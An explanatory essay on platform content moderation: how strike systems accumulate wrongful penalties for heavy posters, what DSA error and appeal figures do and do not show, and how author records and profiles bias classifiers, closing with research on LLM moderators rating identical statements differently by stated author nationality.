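Reddit's Contributor Quality Score is neither fully secret nor fully public. It sorts accounts into five levels, from lowest to highest. When Reddit introduced the score, it described the inputs in general terms but did not publish their weights. The inputs were past actions against the account, signals about the user's network and location, and steps the user had taken to secure the account, such as verifying an email address.

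Reddit's volunteer moderators can use the level in rules for AutoModerator, the site's automatic filter. A community troubled by spam might hold every post from a lowest-level account until a moderator has looked at it, while another community can ignore the score. Reddit makes the account-level judgment, but moderators who know the community decide how to use it, and a user whose post is removed can ask them why.

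Users do not see their level in their settings, but they have found they can look it up by posting in a community whose moderators have set AutoModerator to reply with the author's level.

Reddit's score has a weakness that Tweepcred lacked. It uses signals about network and location, so a careful user on a shared or masked connection could get a low level without breaking any rule. She could verify her email address, but she could not know how much that would help.

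### How outsiders look for shadow bans

The simplest test needs no data. The user opens a private browser window or borrows a second account, searches for her own name, and checks whether her latest reply appears in its thread. If the reply is missing but she can still see it from her own account, the platform is probably hiding it from at least some people.

The result depends on who does the test because of the visibility rules. A friend who follows the user is the wrong person to ask, since X applies far fewer checks to posts from followed accounts. A friend in another country might see a post that a country-specific restriction hides at home. The test also misses demotion, because a post that the ranker has pushed far down the feed still comes up in a search for its exact words.

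Researchers can detect demotion from the view counts that X displays under each post. *Revealing the Secret Power* analysed more than 40 million tweets by over 9 million users about the war between Russia and Ukraine and the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers looked for tweets with unusually low or high view counts and checked whether these counts were related to the posters' opinions, their role in the network or the way they framed events.

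The largest pattern was that tweets linking to outside websites got as little as an eighth of the views, whatever their political position and however reliable the site. Some differences between individual accounts remained, but these are harder to interpret because view counts alone cannot show whether an author was labeled or the ranking formula happened to put her at a disadvantage.

A penalty on links could be mistaken for a shadow ban. The journalist links to news stories for a living, so if the penalty applied to her, she might have an eighth of the audience of a colleague who posts only opinions. To her, this would look just like a label on her account, but X would be applying a rule about links to everybody, without judging her.

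The ranking formula creates other gaps of the same kind. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a model that makes about 60 predictions for each post and viewer, such as how likely the viewer is to like, answer or report the post. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, adds the results and adjusts the total. When several posts by one author compete for places in the same feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose another quarter. So an author's fourth post would keep about 26% of its original score (0.34 × 0.75) in the feed of someone who doesn't follow them.

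A strong post can still find an audience after such a cut to its score. But someone who posts twice as often to win back lost readers may see her views per post fall further, and take that as confirmation that her account is being restricted.

X also gives small accounts occasional help. If the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions, the ranker may lift it to around 15th place in somebody's feed. It lifts only one such post per feed, so most eligible posts get no lift. Suppose a user's posts normally get 300 views, and one that the ranker lifts gets 12,000. If the next three get 300 again, her reach has fallen by 97.5% only because the ranker didn't lift them. People tend to check for a shadow ban just after a drop like this, when an innocent explanation is most likely.

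People can also lose reach because of someone else's violation. When the visibility rules drop a post, the replies beneath it can disappear too, so someone who wrote a popular reply could lose its whole audience even though nothing she wrote was labeled.

Users also overestimate how much hostile users can hurt them by reporting their posts. After the weights became public, people noticed that a report counts 234 against a post and a like only 0.5 in its favour, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the mistake. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, and the formula doesn't count reports that people have already made. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and a 0.02% chance of a report subtracts about 0.047. Mass reporting therefore doesn't lower a post's score through this formula,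 although the reports could still prompt a moderator to look at the post or affect later training of the model.

A suspected shadow ban is more convincing when the drop in views starts on one day, affects posts of every kind, lasts for weeks and occurs mainly among readers who don't follow the author. Searches from a neutral account that fail to find the posts on several days strengthen the case. Few users can gather all this evidence alone, since X shows a total view count under a post without separating followers from other readers.

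## How errors about posts add up to errors about people

A classifier with the same error rate on everyone's posts still makes more mistakes about people who post a lot. Each post is another chance to be wrong, and a strike system adds up the mistakes.

### Three wrongful strikes by chance

Imagine an author who never breaks a rule. She publishes n posts while strikes stay on record, and the platform wrongly removes each post with probability f, the false-positive rate. Assume that every removal brings a strike and that she never appeals. Assume also that the errors are independent, so a mistake about one post makes a mistake about the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that she collects exactly k strikes is then

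P(k) = C(n, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k)

This is the binomial distribution. The middle term is the chance that k particular posts all go wrong, the last is the chance that the others do not, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k posts out of n. When n is large and f is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the expected number of wrongful strikes, λ = n × f:

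P(k) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A platform that penalizes three strikes also penalizes four, so the figure that matters is the chance of at least three. To get it, subtract the chances of none, one and two from 1:

P(3 or more) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

Someone who posts 20 times a day publishes 1,800 posts in 90 days. If f is 0.1%, they can expect 1.8 wrongful strikes. Since e^(−1.8) is about 0.165 and the bracket comes to 4.42, the chance of at least three strikes is 1 − 0.73, or 27%. The exact binomial answer differs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

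| Posts a day | Period | Posts | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 90 | 0.09 | 0.01% |
| 1 | One year | 365 | 0.365 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 90 days | 1,800 | 1.8 | 27% |
| 20 | One year | 7,300 | 7.3 | 98% |

Over 90 days, the heavy poster writes 20 times as many posts as the occasional one and has more than 2,000 times the risk of three strikes. When λ is well below 1, that risk is roughly λ³/6, so it grows with the cube of the number of posts. Small improvements in a classifier are therefore valuable, because halving f cuts the occasional poster's risk by a factor of about eight.

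The platform has the reverse question of how many accounts with three strikes deserve them. Suppose one account in a hundred belongs to a habitual rule-breaker, and all of those accounts reach three strikes within 90 days. Rule-abiding authors then hold only about 1% of the three-strike accounts among people who post once a day, but about 96% among people who post 20 times a day. A moderator who learned from the first group that three strikes are good evidence of habitual rule-breaking would be wrong about nearly every three-strike account in the second.

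### Loosening the assumptions

The one-year figures apply where a strike lasts a year, as at Meta. If strikes expire after 90 days, the heavy poster still has a 27% chance of three strikes in each 90-day period, and so about a 70% chance of reaching three in at least one of four successive periods. Counting 90-day windows that overlap two of those periods raises the chance further.

A higher limit helps more. Facebook first stops a user from posting at the seventh strike, and the heavy poster has a 59% chance of reaching seven wrongful strikes in a year. Her chance of reaching ten, where the 30-day blocks begin, is about 20%.

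Appeals reduce λ. If appeals overturn half of all wrongful strikes, the heavy poster's chance of reaching three falls from 27% to 6% over 90 days, but only from 98% to 71% over a year.

The number of posts judged can also rise suddenly if a platform runs a new classifier over old material. The journalist who wrote about the child-abuse bill has 4,000 posts, and one pass over them all at f = 0.1% would give her a 76% chance of three or more wrongful removals. Platforms do review old posts. On Pinterest, the median gap between a post's creation and the decision about it was 372 days in the second half of 2025. Under Meta's rules, most violations in posts more than 90 days old bring no strike, which is a good safeguard.

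### How often the systems are wrong

The 0.1% comes from Meta, which reported that it wrongly removed less than that share of all content in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale spam. The company was removing millions of pieces of content a day at the time.

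In January 2025 Meta announced that it would make fewer mistakes, partly by waiting for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had since cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, measured weekly. But the share of removals that were wrong fell much less, from between 10% and 20% in December 2024 to about 9% worldwide by mid-2026. The two are compatible, because a company that removes fewer posts of every kind can make far fewer mistakes while the proportion hardly changes. An ordinary user's risk of a wrongful strike has therefore probably fallen a good deal, while a strike already on her record is only somewhat more trustworthy than before. (The comparison is rough, since one figure covers the United States and the other the world.)

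The true rate for an average Facebook user may be well under 0.1%. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish regular moderation reports, and the European Commission says these must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common template. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches.

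If Facebook measured all three figures on the same sample, they limit how large f can be. For every 100 violations, the system misses 48 and wrongly removes about two harmless posts, so about one error in 23 is a wrongful removal. An accuracy that rounds to 100% means that at most 0.5% of decisions are errors, so at most about 0.02% of decisions are wrongful removals. At that rate, the heavy poster has a 0.6% chance of three wrongful strikes over 90 days and an 18% chance over a year.

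The minimum error rate on TikTok seems similar. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide, about 0.5% of uploads, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos were about 0.02% of uploads, and they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. For an average author on a large platform, a rate between 0.02% and 0.1% seems a fair guess.

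Other published figures are less useful than they look. TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%, a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8% for the second half of 2025. Those figures are consistent only if about 96% of the material in the test broke the rules, a far higher share than in an ordinary day's uploads. They measure how TikTok's systems handle content that is already suspect, so an author who posts cooking videos cannot use them to estimate her own risk. Snapchat's accuracy of 84%, precision of 94% and recall of 95% cannot all come from a single sample, whatever share of it broke the rules.

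Reported accuracy also depends on what a company measures. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, its figure under the common template was 91.8%. The company probably measured something different the second time, because its error rate is unlikely to have risen tenfold in six months.

### Errors that repeat

Real errors are not independent. Suppose the journalist follows the child-abuse bill through the legislature and writes 15 posts about it, most of them using the phrase that set off the classifier the first time. If the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of such posts, she has a 60% chance of getting at least three strikes from these posts alone. If errors were independent at f = 0.1%, the chance would be less than one in two million. She is doing the same job as a colleague who covers transport, but three strikes would make her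 look like someone who keeps returning to forbidden material.

An average error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on a few authors. Suppose the platform's published overall rate stays at 0.1%, but the rate is 5% for one author in a hundred and about 0.05% for everyone else. An author in that 1% who posts once a day then has an 83% chance of at least three wrongful strikes within 90 days. Across all authors, wrongful three-strike penalties become about 70 times as common as in the table above, and nearly all of them fall on the same 1%.

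Research on how classifiers treat particular groups suggests that such authors exist. Sap, Card, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Dorn and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested five language models on harmless uses of slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. The models did worst on texts that seemed to come from members of the group the slur targets.

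With a limit of three strikes, the cube relation turns a twofold difference into roughly an eightfold difference in penalties for people who post occasionally. Neither study tested the systems platforms run today, and newer models make fewer mistakes overall, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

The DSA reports could in principle reveal some of these gaps, because the template includes accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. LinkedIn gave figures for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which hides minorities such as Hungarian speakers in Romania, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The template doesn't cover dialect or subject, so even a complete report would not show the gap that affects the journalist.

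Automation makes repeated errors more likely, because a single model tends to misread a phrase the same way each time, which ten human reviewers would not all do. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that software carried out 81% of removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, including 77% of those for child sexual exploitation but only 15% of those for bullying. So a person seldom makes the decision in the category that could bring the journalist the harshest penalty. TikTok relies on software even more. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, as Social Media Today (2026) reported. Its EU moderation staff had shrunk to 3,738 from 6,354 in October 2024.

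One wrong judgment can lead to many wrong removals. Facebook's software compares new posts with links, images and text that the company has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes anything identical or nearly identical. If the company misjudged a poster, someone who shared it with five local groups could lose all five posts.

Errors can also cluster in time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives during "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Such a short spike barely changes a quarterly average, but someone who posted heavily during it could have gone from a clean record to several strikes.

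*Identification of False Positives Within Social Media Integrity Enforcement* (2024), a published technical disclosure, describes a second model that estimates how likely the first is to be wrong and can hold back action against a user. This second model would help with repeated errors only if its training data showed where the first model goes wrong. If that data came from the reviewers who misread a dialect, the second model would probably make the same mistakes.

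### A ratio instead of a count

Three flags are stronger evidence against an author with ten posts than against one with 2,000. At f = 0.1%, only about one rule-abiding author in eight million would get three wrongful flags in ten posts. In 2,000 posts, a rule-abiding author would get two on average, and about a third of such authors would get three or more. A strike count treats the two accounts alike. None of the five strike systems compared earlier adjusts for the number of posts, at least in its published rules.

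Dividing flags by posts is the obvious remedy, but it works badly for newcomers. Someone whose first post sets off a false alarm has a flag rate of 100%. The usual solution is to begin with an assumption about a typical account, called a prior, and let the account's own record gradually outweigh it. One convenient prior is the Beta(1, 99) distribution, which works as if the platform had already seen 100 posts from the account and flagged one. After k flags in n posts, the estimated rate is

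(1 + k) / (100 + n)

| Flags | Posts | Simple ratio | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 0.05% |

The newcomer with one flag now looks only a little worse than average. The account with three flags in ten posts has an estimated rate about 19 times that of the account with three in 2,000, which matches common sense. The smaller account's true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, and a careful platform would consider that uncertainty before imposing a penalty. A prior average of 1% is a reasonable starting point for Meta, which removes slightly less than 1% of all content.

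A spammer could lower his ratio of violations to posts by adding thousands of harmless posts, which software can write easily. The ratio also ignores severity, and nobody should be able to offset a death threat with harmless posts. So a ratio suits the minor, frequent violations for which platforms use strikes, but serious threats need a separate rule.

A ratio also doesn't correct repeated errors. An author whose dialect draws false flags on 5% of her posts will have about 100 false flags after 2,000 posts, and an estimated rate of 4.8%. More posts make the platform more confident in the wrong conclusion. To fix that, someone has to look at what the flagged posts have in common and ask whether the author or the classifier is the more likely cause.

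### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Platforms publish far more about appeals than about errors, so readers can mistake appeal figures for error rates. Under the DSA, users can ask a platform to reconsider a moderation decision. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have challenged this way. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million).

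Precision, which DSA reports now include, is closer to an error rate than the reversal rate is. The reversal rate covers only the decisions that users chose to challenge. Maynard nevertheless calls it the closest thing under the DSA to "a self-graded error rate". X treated it similarly in an earlier DSA report, saying that its possible rate of error "is represented by" the number of appeals and the number that succeeded.

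TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million cases. In the same half-year it reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. So users complained about roughly 6% of decisions, and TikTok reversed fewer than 3%. The overall error rate would be below 3% if all the unchallenged decisions were right, but 46% if they were wrong as often as the challenged ones. The reversal rate alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

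The smaller figure is a problem for TikTok too. A precision of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of its removals are wrong, slightly less than the share it reversed on appeal. Either nearly everyone with a wrongful removal appealed, which is hard to believe, or many reversals corrected something other than a plain mistake, or the precision figure is too high. Differences in what the reports count could also explain part of the discrepancy.

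A platform can have both a low reversal rate and low precision. YouTube reversed only 9.6% of complaints, the lowest rate Maynard lists, but also reported the lowest precision of the eight platforms, 86%, for user content. A low reversal rate may mean that a platform makes few mistakes, that it seldom admits them, or that many users complain without good reason.

YouTube seems to favour the last explanation. It imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the half-year, more than 90% of all such suspensions that Maynard counts. The rule stops people from flooding the system with complaints, but it could also affect an author whose posts a classifier keeps misjudging. If she appeals every time and the reviewers keep repeating the classifier's error, her complaints will look unfounded, and she would lose the means of contesting her wrongful removals.

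TikTok (2026) also cited its reversals as data about "the accuracy of our moderation", reporting that it later restored under 5% of the videos it removed. This share has a better denominator than Maynard's because it includes every removal. But mistaken removals that nobody appeals count as correct, so the share can only understate the problem.

Independent bodies reverse platforms' decisions more often. Maynard finds that 85.5% of disputes decided outside the platforms went against them, and suggests that either stronger cases reach this stage or the platforms' own reviews favor the platforms too much. But much of the high rate is probably due to platforms not sending the disputed material. Between April 2025 and March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, found for the user by default in 72% of its decisions for this reason (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It ruled against the platforms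 in 88% of all its decisions, but in only 59% of those where it could look at the content.

The 59% includes disputes over posts that platforms had left up. For removed posts the figure was 52%, from nearly 600 cases. It varied by policy, from zero for misinformation, where the Centre upheld all 12 removals, to 65% for restricted goods such as drugs and weapons. The 65% may mean that classifiers struggle with writing about drug policy, but people choose which cases to bring, and the numbers are small.

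### Error rates for accounts

No platform's report gives the share of its account penalties that were wrong. Meta's precision figure applies only to content. The DSA template covers errors by automated systems and outcomes of complaints, but not the number of mistaken account penalties. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of user appeals, but that figure combines posts and accounts, so readers cannot tell whether an appeal against a suspension is more or less likely to succeed than one over a single post.

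The DSA also created a public Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a record, called a statement of reasons, for each moderation decision. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million in the second half of 2025. More than three-quarters of Meta's entries, over 175 million, were about accounts. Entries contain no identifier for the user or the post, so researchers cannot tell whether ten entries describe ten people or one person ten times, which they would need to know to measure how errors accumulate.

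The entries on automation are unreliable too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports, yet they marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, although the timestamps show decisions on the day of posting. The totals also disagree. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, while the database has about 170,000. Dividing known mistakes by the database total would therefore give a number that depends mostly on how the platform records its actions.

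A single error rate for all accounts could mislead even with good data. TikTok removed 148 million fake accounts worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, plus 24 million that it suspected of belonging to children under 13. If most of the fake accounts were obvious bots, the overall error rate would be tiny even if TikTok wrongly removed a large share of the real people who had strikes. A more useful error rate would cover only accounts that a platform penalized for their posts, with heavy and occasional posters shown separately.

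Appeals Centre Europe has come closest to an outside check. Since June 2025 it has received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, and over 5,000 were within its remit. By the end of March 2026 it had been able to examine the content in fewer than 150 cases, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. The Centre says that platforms often fail to find the content or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some platforms also argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the procedure, which the Centre disputes.

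In one of the Centre's cases, TikTok suspended a Romanian user over a post that it considered hate speech. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, which TikTok did. The journalist could not take a dispute to the Centre, because it does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material.

The Centre also asks platforms only for the last post that counted against an account. That is enough when a single post led to the ban, but when a user loses her account after several strikes, the Centre checks only the final one. A proper audit would draw a random sample of penalized accounts and review every strike on each of them. Meta already has some of the processes this would need. It said in December 2025 that it regularly audits accounts banned under its policy on dangerous organisations, and that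 it was checking other bans to make sure they did not rest on policies that no longer exist. It has not published how many bans failed those checks.

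## How an author's record changes the reading of the next post

The calculations so far assumed that a platform applies the same test to every post, whoever wrote it. If the platform also considers the author's record, one wrongful flag makes the next more likely, and the later flags then seem to confirm the first.

### Where the record comes in

The simplest way to use a record is to lower the removal threshold for people who have been flagged. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.9 from accounts with a clean record, and above 0.7 from accounts with a recent flag. If the journalist writes another sentence about the child-abuse bill and it scores 0.8, the platform removes it, but would leave up the same sentence from a colleague with a clean record.

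A platform can also check some people more often than others. Imagine two authors who each break a minor rule in one post out of 100. Moderators look at 5% of one author's posts and, because of an old flag, at 50% of the other's. Even if the moderators never make a mistake, they will find ten times as many violations by the author with the flag.

The record can also go into the classifier itself as a feature, meaning one of the inputs from which the model calculates its score. During training the model works out how much weight to give the record and how much to give the words. The effect resembles Bayes' rule for combining earlier knowledge with new evidence:

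odds that the post breaks the rules = odds for this author's posts in general × strength of the wording as evidence

Say some wording is 20 times as common in posts that break the rules as in posts that don't. If an author breaks the rules in 1% of posts, the odds that a post with this wording breaks them are 1/99 × 20, or about 0.2, which is a probability of 17%. If an author breaks the rules in 5% of posts, the odds for a post with the same wording are 5/95 × 20, or about 1.05, which is a probability of 51%.

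This reasoning is good as long as the 5% is right. But if the 5% comes from the same classifier's earlier flags, and the classifier misreads this phrase every time, the platform counts the same misreading twice, once in judging the post's wording and once in the author's record.

X's spam check and Reddit's contributor score, both described earlier, already work partly this way, since an author's standing can determine whether a post gets examined.

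### Two authors and one wrongful flag

Anna and Ben each post twice a day, or 180 times in 90 days, and neither ever breaks a rule. Flags expire after 90 days. The platform wrongly flags 0.1% of posts from accounts with no current flag, 0.3% from accounts with one, and 1% from accounts with two or more. These rates are invented. On the first day, the classifier wrongly flags one of Anna's posts.

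| Over the next 90 days | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new wrongful flag | 16% | 42% |
| Chance of reaching three flags, if the record raises the error rate | 1.6% | 24% |
| Chance of reaching three flags, if every post gets the same test | 0.08% | 1.4% |

Anna would be worse off than Ben under any system that counts flags, because she starts with one. But using her record to judge her later posts makes her about 17 times as likely to reach three flags.

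After 90 days, an analyst comparing many such accounts would see that those with an earlier flag had received a new one about two and a half times as often as those without. This would look like evidence that a flag identifies a certain kind of person. If engineers then train the next model on these outcomes, it will learn to give the record more weight, even though Anna and Ben behaved identically.

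Not everyone gets stuck in this loop. Anna has a 58% chance of getting no new flag before her first one expires, which would put her back where Ben is. An author who posts 20 times a day and starts with one flag would expect about 16 more in 90 days, since the second flag raises the error rate again. Her chance of getting none is below 1%, compared with 17% for an equally active author who starts with a clean record.

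Reversing a flag on appeal also doesn't by itself undo the flag's effect on later judgments. If Anna's first flag is reversed after she has received two more, the platform would have to judge the two later posts again at the ordinary threshold. Deleting only the first flag would leave her with two that she might not have received without it.

### Adding the author to the classifier

Researchers began giving classifiers information about authors because it made the classifiers more accurate. The best-known early example is *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used about 16,000 tweets that others had labelled as racist, sexist or neither, and mapped which of the roughly 1,800 authors followed each other. An algorithm turned each author's place in this network into a list of 200 numbers, so that authors in the same circle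 got similar lists. The researchers called this list the author's profile, and it contained nothing the author had written.

Mishra and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. A simple model based on strings of letters scored 83.8%, and adding the author's profile raised that to 87.6%. Most of the gain came from sexist tweets, where F1 rose ten points and recall rose from 64% to 79%. They traced this to the 527 people who had written those tweets, many of whom were closely connected, so the profile indicated which group an author belonged to.

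They also tested a model that was given only the author's profile, not the tweet. It caught 75% of the sexist tweets, but about a third of the tweets it labelled sexist were not. It was useless for racist tweets, with an F1 below 1%. Only five people had written those, and some of the five had no connections in the network, so the method gave them the same blank profile as everyone else without connections.

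Adding the author's profile led the model to label as sexist some tweets that the text-only model had not flagged. Apart from the names of the people it addressed, one of these tweets contained only the words "her response is pretty terrifying". The annotators, who had seen the surrounding conversation, had also labeled it sexist. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the profile stood in for the conversation, which the model could not see. That is reasonable, but it also means that anyone from the same circle who wrote those words about a horror film would be more likely to get the same label.

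Other researchers got less from the idea. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* reports no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of the users posting it, and only slight improvements from adding user features in datasets from three languages. Network features helped most consistently, as they had for Mishra. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) profiled users more directly, by their past tweets.

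### Learning who was writing

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) describes a flaw in the data that Mishra used. Two people had written 65% of its hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other 96% of the racist ones. A program that labelled everything by those two people hateful and everything else harmless would reach an F1 of 87%.

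That is about what Mishra's best model scored, though the match is rough because the two figures average the categories differently. Mishra's test allowed tweets by the same person in both the training and test data, so some of the gain from the profiles probably came from the model recognising individuals, and nobody can tell from the published scores how much.

Arango and colleagues examined two other models, with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both had let test material leak into the training, and fixing that lowered the scores to 73% and 80%. The researchers then divided the data so that no author appeared on both sides, and the scores fell to 44% and 35%. (A division like this leaves few racist tweets by anyone other than the dominant author, so part of the fall reflects how narrow the data was.)

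They also tried a remedy, capping the number of tweets from any one person and adding hateful tweets from another collection. Training two models on the new mixture raised their F1 for hateful tweets on a third, unseen dataset from about 21% to 53% for one and 62% for the other, with half as many training examples.

The organisers of that third dataset had refused to reveal which tweets came from the same person, citing EU privacy law and arguing that hate-speech detection should be about language and not users. Arango and colleagues concluded that it is "not only about language, but also about users". A classifier should not judge people by who they are, but its makers have to know who wrote which posts to check whether it does.

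The problem persists. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, trained ordinary hate-speech classifiers only on the text of posts, then tried to identify each post's author from the models' internal representations. On tweets by ten people, from the same collection that Arango criticised, they named the right author 88% of the time, compared with 84% using the same model before hate-speech training and 53% by always guessing the most frequent author. On Reddit comments by 25 people, they were right 40% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and hate-speech training had not increased their accuracy.

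The share of harmless posts wrongly flagged also differed from author to author, averaging 16% on the Twitter data with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. That spread is worrying but imprecise, because the least active authors had only about five tweets in the test. The representations show that a post's writing still contains clues to its author after the name is removed, as it is in some of the technical designs discussed later. Someone with no record could get higher scores because she writes like a person whose posts dominated the training data.

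### Later bans and bad days

How much a flagged post reveals about its author is partly an empirical question. Justin Cheng of Stanford and several colleagues published two studies on this, and the results look contradictory.

In *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015) studied 18 months of comments on CNN, Breitbart and the games site IGN, nearly 40 million posts. They compared people whom moderators had permanently banned with equally active people who were never banned, and trained a model to tell the two groups apart by their first ten posts. Its AUC was 0.82, and 0.80 with only the first five posts. AUC is the chance that the model rates a random banned user as more likely to be banned than a random user who never was, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

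In a sample where half of the users were later banned, a fifth of the people the model flagged never were. On CNN, only 3.3% of users were later banned. The published accuracy figures imply that the model caught about two-thirds of the users who were later banned and wrongly flagged about a sixth of the others. At those rates, only about one in ten of the people it flagged on CNN would go on to be banned. The model could help moderators decide whose posts to read first, but it is too inaccurate to justify penalties.

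The model's best predictor was also the moderators' own past behaviour. On CNN, the share of a user's posts that moderators had already deleted gave an AUC of 0.73 by itself, while all the text features together gave 0.62. The same moderators decided on both deletions and bans, so the model was partly predicting the moderators' decisions from their earlier ones. Still, it reached 0.79 without any information from moderators. Outside raters who saw only the text also gave lower marks to the early posts of users who were later banned (3.0 out of 5 on CNN, against 3.5 for other users), so some of these users did behave worse from the start.

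The 2015 study also contains the best evidence of the loop among human moderators. Cheng and colleagues paired posts of similar quality, one from the beginning of a user's time on the site and one from the end. Moderators were more likely to delete the later post if the user was eventually banned, but timing made no difference for other users. They concluded that the communities had become less tolerant of the banned users, regardless of what those users wrote.

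They then compared people who had at least four of their first five posts deleted with people who wrote equally well but had one or none deleted. The first group's next five posts were worse than the second group's. If the deletions caused this, the loop can make a record accurate after the fact, because people treated as troublemakers start to behave like troublemakers. But quality was measured with a weak classifier (AUC 0.70), and the deleted posts may have been worse in ways it missed. If so, both effects would be smaller.

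Two years later, *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) reported an experiment with 667 people recruited online. Participants took a quiz that was either easy or nearly impossible, and then had to comment on an article about Hillary Clinton. The first three comments beneath the article were civil for some participants and abusive for others. Two raters who did not know the conditions judged whether each new comment was trolling, which they defined broadly enough to include irrelevant remarks.

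After the easy quiz and civil comments, 35% of participants' comments were trolling. A hard quiz or abusive comments alone raised that to nearly half, and both together raised it to 68%. The researchers assigned people to conditions without regard to their character, so the situation caused the difference. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary life, because the participants were paid, anonymous and obliged to write something.

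The same team found a similar pattern in 16.5 million real comments on CNN. People with no earlier flags wrote 26% of the flagged posts. A model given information on who wrote the preceding comments in the thread and whether they had been flagged predicted the next flag with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a model given the user's whole history of flags. A model given all of this information reached 0.78.

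A flag still helped predict another. Among people with no earlier flags, those who had just received one were flagged for their next post in a different discussion 4.6% of the time, against 2.1% for similar people who had not. The risk was about twice as high, but more than 95% of the next posts were not flagged. The risk was highest when the next post came within five minutes and declined as more time passed, as one would expect if the cause was a bad mood. Moderators who impose a penalty or lower the threshold for 90 days are assuming a much more durable trait.

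The two studies are compatible because they look at different people. The 2015 study selected users whom moderators eventually banned, while the 2017 analysis of CNN excluded them to study everyone else. A small group of users write early posts that are a fair guide to their later ones, and a much larger group sometimes write something bad. One flagged post isn't enough to tell which group its author is in, but most people with one flagged post are probably in the larger group.

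### The same words under another name

Platforms increasingly use large language models as moderators, and they can easily add an author's name, country or record to the text the model reads. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested the effect of such information in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no source and again under nine different attributions, such as "a person from France" or another model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

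When the statements had no source, the four models mostly agreed with one another, and their average ratings were above 90 out of 100. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered all four models' ratings. DeepSeek's fell by about 6 points across all topics and by 24 on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's fell by 14 and o3-mini's by less than 3. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points could have been chance. Telling the models that the author was a model instead of a person changed the ratings by less than one point.

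The effect on a single text can be much larger than the average. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 when told that "a person" had written it and at 0 when told that "a person from China" had. It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a defence of public healthcare at 95 when it came from "a person" and at 0 when it came from "a person from the USA". The models seem to have marked the statements down for not fitting the author, which may be a more general fault than hostility to one country.

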